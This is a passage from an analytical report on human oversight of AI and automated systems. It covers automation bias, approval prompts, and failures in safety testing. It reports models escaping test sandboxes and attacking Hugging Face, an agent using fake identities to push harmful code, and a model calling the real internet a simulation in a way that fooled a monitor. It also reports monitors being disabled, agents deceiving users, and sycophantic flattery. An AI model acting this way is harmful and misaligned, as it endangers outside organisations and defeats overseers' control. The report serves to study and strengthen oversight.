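Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave a more general explanation, the "dilemma of control". A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, the technology has become "part of the whole economics and social fabric" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018, a technology policy blog). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes this as a conflict between knowledge and control, since many harmful effects appear only as people deploy a technology and use it more widely.

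Collingridge's argument about control holds where hardware is involved. Many older Teslas had no cabin camera, and a software update couldn't add one. His argument fits online services less well, because Microsoft could limit Bing's chats for everyone at once. Railway's case falls between these two. It changed its interface within a week, but chose a delay that wouldn't break its customers' existing scripts.

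Most makers of the 20 systems had some warning before the harm, so the argument about knowledge fits these cases less well. The dilemma therefore explains why repairs were slow better than it explains why checks were missing.

### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are a normal result of how a system is built. Popchanovska and colleagues explain that his theory concerns systems with both interactive complexity, which lets small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling, where one step leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene.

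The loss of the F/A-18 fits this description, at least on Hawley's account, because it would have been hard to predict that a false radar track, automatic mode and a misjudged order would combine. Überlingen shows that a safeguard can add complexity, since the crews could receive contradictory instructions only because TCAS had given them a second source of advice.

But the theory does little to justify leaving out a confirmation step. A pause before an irreversible action loosens the coupling whatever caused the error, so a designer can see its value without predicting the accident. A delay on deletions would have helped PocketOS whether its agent had misread an instruction, guessed wrongly or followed a hacker's command.

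### When learning from use is reasonable

Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to correct instead of trying to predict their effects better. This advice supports a defence of companies that add safeguards as problems appear. Every check takes time or money, some problems emerge only when many people use a system, and a company that tried to foresee everything would never release anything. Lupo likewise wants AI law to be flexible enough to change as incidents reveal more about the risks. The defence is reasonable when the harm is small, people can undo it, and the company repairs the system quickly.

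Five of the 11 systems that got their safeguard after harm fail this test because people died: Patriot, the A300, Autopilot, Uber's test cars and, if the court accepts the Raine family's account, ChatGPT. The other six mostly did harm that people could at least partly undo. But Facebook, YouTube, xAI and Amazon had already had the check that failed, so they had less to learn about why they needed it. The pandemic gives YouTube the best excuse of the four.

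The defence works best for Replit, which reversed most of the harm and changed its product within days. It is weaker for Railway, which couldn't tell PocketOS for more than a day whether its data was recoverable. A company that wants to rely on undoing harm should find out whether it can do so before it releases the product.

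## Whether the added human step works

A check added after one failure may still miss the next. Patriot crews kept making the same kinds of error in tests after the Army changed its procedures. NHTSA appears not to have settled whether Tesla's recall remedy made drivers watch the road. Experiments give clearer evidence, because researchers can plant a known error and count how many people catch it.

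### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only under four conditions. The person must be able to change the system's behavior or its effects. They must know enough to see the danger and how to avert it. They must be in control of their own actions, which includes being able to stay attentive, and they must want to do the job well.

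A reviewer needs information, time, skill and the power to stop the system. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could hold fire but had too little information, and the advisers in the Polish job centres could change a result but had too little time.

Many laws require a human reviewer without any check that these conditions hold. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others, such as Canada's directive on automated decision-making, emphasise an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice, or call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people mostly can't do the supervising these policies require, and that the promise of supervision makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty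 algorithms.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would be slow, and it has no obvious equivalent for a private company releasing a coding agent. Oversight also sometimes works, since Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. But asking for evidence first is reasonable when results vary this much. Policy has not moved far in that direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in US plans for government AI.

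### Automation bias in the clinic

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which Kahn and colleagues call errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They also showed the radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

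| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. The effect in a real clinic may therefore be smaller or larger. The figures also compare good advice with bad advice, not with having no advice.

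*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram readers' performance with and without a real AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms on their own and again six weeks later with AI support. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In another 14 cases, where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it.

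The AI therefore did more damage by flagging nothing than by raising a false alarm, perhaps because a false alarm gives readers a specific spot to examine and dismiss. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers attributed the missed cancers to readers searching less when the AI had not highlighted the right area. The study was small and used one company's software, which the readers had little experience with. Every reader also worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the results.

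People don't always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because its first opinions included more false alarms.

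How well people catch errors also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more errors when they had to correct each wrong figure they rejected. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. An approval prompt in a coding agent has a similar imbalance, since approving takes one keystroke and refusing may mean working out what the agent should do instead.

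### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied 36 programmers supervising a coding agent. Each had the agent write six short functions. Two were correct, two failed an automatic test, and two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the test. For example, one function was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds.

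Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often they just reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Only 35 cases included a targeted check that could reveal the defect, such as entering a charge and an equal refund to see if the balance came to zero. In five of those, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

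Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they didn't (5.8 minutes), but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had produced a correct solution in between. Only six people faced the second sequence, so this is weak evidence at most.

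### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead.

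The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. In this test, a person clicking through prompts would have stopped almost no commands that the classifier missed.

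Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers failed to block commands, because they missed about 83% of them even early on. Many may never have read the prompts closely or may not have understood them.

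In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They aren't necessarily being careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic contrasts this with plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before starting, and of which users reject 39%. This suggests that people engage more with plans, though they may reject one because they want a different feature or a simpler design rather than because they spotted a danger.

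Many users had already removed much of the check. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

The test has important limits. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The 13.6% rate is therefore probably too low for developers protecting their own work, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these limits to explain fully.

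Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company looked only at sessions that its safety system had flagged, and used a model to grade them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the system flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode will look safer than it is. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

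### How the classifier fails

An earlier report, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a worse figure. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

In the classifier's first stage, a quick filter, instructed to err towards blocking, checks each action that the standard rules don't already allow. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted because frequent interruptions would have made the agent tiresome to use.

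In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not necessarily authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The user could have settled this in a second, so prompting the user is still worthwhile for questions of this sort.

Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Both statements are consistent with the test of 1,053 people, which measured how people typically respond to prompts rather than how well a careful expert can do.

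### From a human check to a machine check

Auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose manual approval, and Claude Code returns to it after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Claude Code is still listed among the 20 systems as "in place at release" because of its confirmation step, but by default a technical limit has now replaced most of that step. Anthropic can reasonably defend the change, because it replaced one safeguard with another and published a comparison of the two. However, developers may also stop reviewing high-stakes changes, because the default doesn't distinguish them from other changes and the advice to review them comes at the end of a long announcement.

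### Losing the skill to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will get worse, because using agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over in the rare and difficult cases. A developer who no longer writes code gradually gets worse at judging it, and a beginner may never learn to judge it.

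Companies often use people's approval as a signal when they train models, which could create a feedback loop. A tired user may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it. If training counts this as success, later models will produce more such summaries, which are even harder to question.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect. It comes from other kinds of automation, from developers' own accounts, and from early studies such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of this measures whether developers catch fewer errors after a year of using agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success at fixing defects, although a single session with 36 people couldn't detect a slow decline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*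 (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be changing how they oversee agents, from approving each step to watching for trouble, rather than simply overseeing them less.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They group their remedies under six headings:

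- Strategic friction: reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- Decision design: the agent presents a finished batch of related work for review, and software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Behavioural monitoring: the organisation tracks whether reviews are getting shorter, or plants known errors to see if reviewers catch them.
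- Training: people regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Workload: reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Role design: the reviewer has the right expertise and doesn't benefit from approving the work.

Several of these measures take up the time that people use agents to save, and monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as acknowledged in the paper. Planted errors, such as Anthropic's fake dangerous command, are probably the most useful because they directly measure whether the check works.

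### Who takes the blame

A human check that doesn't reduce the danger can still change who gets blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents in which a person took the blame for a system they only partly controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

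*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI and lists Uber's crash in Tempe among its examples. It also gives a hypothetical case in which a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug and a nurse is blamed for missing the mistake, because checking the chatbot has become the nurse's job. People can be blamed even if no company directs the blame at them. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants judging a failure shared by a human and an AI shifted responsibility towards the human, sometimes even when they were that human.

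The operator in Tempe deserves some blame because she was looking at her phone, but Uber had also weakened the other safeguards around her. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs power, knowledge and self-control both to oversee a system effectively and to be morally responsible, so a reviewer who lacks them can't do the job and doesn't deserve the blame for failing. A company that names a person as its safeguard should therefore be able to show that the person had all three.

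### Fewer and larger decisions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two ways of guarding the same coding agent, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. If a careful review takes two minutes, five reviews take ten minutes and 500 take almost 17 hours. The reviewer in the second setup will therefore have to skim, although most people would think that setup safer.

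The better design has software handle routine actions and people make decisions that are hard to undo or depend on what the user wants, such as deleting live data, spending money or approving a plan. But then no person sees what the software wrongly lets through. The mammogram readers show this danger, since they missed more cancers when the AI had flagged nothing. Technical limits, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, are therefore still necessary in case the software or the person makes a mistake.

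Asking for approval less often won't help if the reviewer sees only the agent's account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, so software should also check that later actions stay within the approved plan. For a deletion, the prompt could show the hosting service's record of what the storage volume contains, when someone last used it and whether a separate backup exists. Anthropic applied the same principle to its classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't lead it to a bad decision. A human reviewer also needs the explanation, but should look at the evidence first.

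## What pre-deployment evaluations catch and miss

Most of the checks described so far were added after a failure in use showed they were needed. A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. Like certification in aviation, it is meant to reveal the need for checks before a failure in use. Anthropic uses these tests to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs, according to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). In 2026, however, several tests went wrong, and models under test broke into other organisations' computers.

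### From a test to a safeguard

A test leads to a safeguard in four steps:

1. Choose a danger: the company decides what to look for, such as an agent that deletes data nobody asked it to delete.
2. Test the model: testers set tasks in which the danger could appear, often with some safeguards switched off so that they can measure everything the model is able to do.
3. Compare the result with a threshold: ideally, the company has decided in advance which result would require action.
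4. Act: the company adds a safeguard, restricts who can use the model, or holds back the release.

Pre-deployment evaluation can fail at any step. Nobody tests for a danger they haven't thought of, and the test tasks may differ from real use. The threshold for action may be vague enough for a company to explain away a bad result. A safeguard may apply only to the public product, even if employees have been using the model for months.

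Pre-deployment evaluations can also miss rare failures. If testers run an agent 300 times and it never deletes the wrong data, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1% (roughly three divided by the number of runs). At a million similar tasks a day in deployment, the agent could still delete the wrong data up to 10,000 times daily. A few hundred clean runs are therefore a poor reason to leave out a confirmation step before deletions.

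### Two releases that testing changed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company's safety policy required them for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had tested its earlier models and ruled out this ability. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had the ability.

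Most of Anthropic's safeguards were technical limits, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers about certain weapons. Anthropic also required two people to authorise access to the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. It added this confirmation step without waiting for a theft. Nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented an attack, but acting on an unclear evaluation result was sensible. With MCAS, by contrast, Boeing kept its assumption about pilots' reactions even after a test pilot had responded far too slowly.

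Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general release. The model was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic offered it to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems first. The partners included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Anthropic said that its safety policy had not required the restriction, so the company acted on its own judgement of the model's abilities rather than a threshold set in advance. The judgement looks sound, but another company could have seen the same results and released the model.

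The restriction also depended on other companies' security. eWeek reported that, since the model's launch, a few unauthorised people had apparently been using it through a contractor's system. Anthropic investigated and found no evidence that they had got beyond that system.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. The update had scored well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could confirm this.

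People who reviewed OpenAI's update before release noticed something wrong, but their opinion had no fixed weight against the scores. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it within days. It later admitted that the decision was wrong, added a test for flattery, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good. That promise may matter more than the new test, which covers only flattery.

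Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. It trained two versions of the model, the first with exercises that taught it to accept failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. The second was trained without these exercises and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more usable. That version had done slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour in the incidents described below.

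In both cases, the people who tried the two versions preferred the worse one, and the safety tests were too weak to outweigh their preference.

### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could attack software. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

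OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, because they would have spoiled the measurement. The tests also lacked a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, although this would not have interfered with the measurement. OpenAI already ran these monitors on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

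People also missed several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed some of the early signs in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's August technical report. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, before the leaders of the response understood what the agents had been doing. The break-in began on July 11. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI realised only on July 20 that its own models were probably responsible.

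A monitor might not have been enough, since staff had already received one alert in June, traced it to real activity by the agents in a test, and let the test continue. OpenAI therefore changed its rules for staff as well as its monitoring. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in any test or in the main kind of later-stage training. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

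Software can do a lot in thirty minutes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports roughly 17,600 automated actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or about 150 every half hour. OpenAI is also working on a technical limit that would end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

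OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within two days the company found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

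Nobody had properly checked that the environment was sealed, and nobody was monitoring these tests live. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic examined, so a random 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance of including any of those six.

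Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and its monitoring of agents, but it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "what this work missed was evaluations." It has since added software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits and monitor each run live.

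When Anthropic replayed the first three incidents to its monitors, the new blocking software reliably caught the behaviour. An older monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, would probably have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true, flagging only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

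This result is a concern for OpenAI, whose fix relies heavily on monitors that read reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not fully solve the problem, because in another of the incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have noticed nothing if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. It would be safer to run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that sees only the actions.

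### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, had its own incident in the same month. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

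In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A maintainer refused. The project ordinarily requires a person to approve each change from outside, and this step stopped the attack before AISI knew about it. AISI found no harm from the incidents, but conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

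AISI's general security monitoring flagged the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. But nothing was monitoring the test itself while it ran. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Railway made a similar mistake when it kept an interface designed for scripts after customers began using agents.

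| Organisation | Oversight missing from the tests | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning monitors; a firm rule on when to stop a test | Compulsory monitors; a pause if staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | Checks that the environment was sealed; live monitoring of these tests | Software that blocks escapes and alerts a person; rules for outside testers |
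| AISI | Live monitoring; detailed limits on internet access | Live monitoring that can block actions; tighter limits on internet access |

Some of the missing safeguards were already in use elsewhere in the same organizations. OpenAI monitored its coding agents, Anthropic monitored some other tests, and AISI had detailed network controls on all its other evaluations.

Meta also disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments, checked its own tests too and reported in a security update that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

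### Did the tests do their job?

AISI regards its incident as the kind of discovery testing is meant to make, because it revealed a danger before developers widely release more capable models. This view has some merit, since the institute learned that an agent could deceive real people without anyone telling it to, and published the finding within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American, though he thought live monitoring should have been running from the start.

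The argument fits Anthropic's incidents less well. A test can reveal a problem before release only if somebody looks at what happened in it. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found it in August, long after releasing the finished model. By then, that model had also deleted PocketOS's database. The two failures were different, so an earlier discovery might not have prevented the deletion, but would have given Anthropic months more to study how its models behave when a task can't be done as intended.

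Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw the incidents as a failure of oversight. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told the magazine. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the decisions of the people who told these systems to hack and gave them the means to do it.

Martin's view is more convincing on human oversight. Testers had a good reason to switch off filters that refuse hacking tasks, because they can't measure a model's abilities if it refuses. They had no comparable reason to leave out a monitor that steps in only when a model goes outside the test. The organisations added that monitoring after their models had attacked outsiders, just as oversight followed a failure in most of the 20 systems. These incidents are not among the 20 because they occurred during testing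 rather than after a release.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", since agents will be much better at finding holes in six months. She wants developers to remove the models' motivation to cheat as well. That is a reason to work on training, but companies can't yet be sure that their training has succeeded, which strengthens the case for live monitoring too.

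### How well tests predict behaviour

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. It also warns that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and then cause harm in use.

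Later evidence shows that models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in the tests.

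Hsu and Arnesen then looked for the reason. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in deployment.

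The study covers only one company's models and one kind of test, so it does not show that safety tests are generally too pessimistic. A model could misjudge another test in a way that makes it look safer than it is. OpenAI now tracks the gap, which shows how far to trust a given test. But it can do so only after people start using a model, so the first users still depend on the uncorrected result.

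Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it turned its incidents into new tests. One test gives a model a hacking task that it can't solve within the rules, in a simulated version of the internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In its reasoning during every harmful run, the model described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. It was right, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the models would cause harm in real use. They are better evidence that the newer models are safer than Mythos 5, although Anthropic is wary of using them to rank its models precisely.

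A test is more trustworthy if it catches a model known to be bad. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. The simulation can therefore detect at least one kind of dangerous model. But Anthropic built it after the attack, and wrote that its earlier testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company still considers it an unsolved problem to build tests that reliably reveal every failure before release.

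### Testing the company as well as the model

Pre-deployment tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is correct. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the attack, so that model would never have had a release test.

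Checks during development can catch problems that a final test would find too late. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was learning to cheat on its tasks.

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tried to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as whole companies by examining their most capable internal models and their monitoring. It documented 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The companies' monitors caught many harmful behaviours but varied in quality. One METR researcher, acting as a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort,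 though monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered planning notes.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without anyone's knowledge or permission. This gave the companies a general warning roughly two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI still ran its tests without monitors.

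Outside reviewers can also question how a company interprets its results. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In the autumn, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use if a company and a careful reviewer can disagree about whether the same model has crossed it.

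These reviewers work on terms the companies largely set. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. The team had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit they were conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

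In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. By then, the company had agreed to give METR's researchers the same access to its systems as employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Wider access makes a reviewer more likely to notice a test running without a monitor, but the reviewer still needs the company's agreement to get that access and has no power to stop the test.

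## Ways to find a missing safeguard before release

A pre-deployment evaluation can miss a danger nobody thought to test for. Engineers in older industries look for such dangers by analysing the design, which they can do before there is a system to run.

### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. Older methods mostly look for components that could fail. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also considers accidents in which every component worked as designed. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software treated false signals from the landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements.

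An analysis has five steps, following the outline in *RL-STPA* (2026):

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards (states of the whole system that could lead to them).
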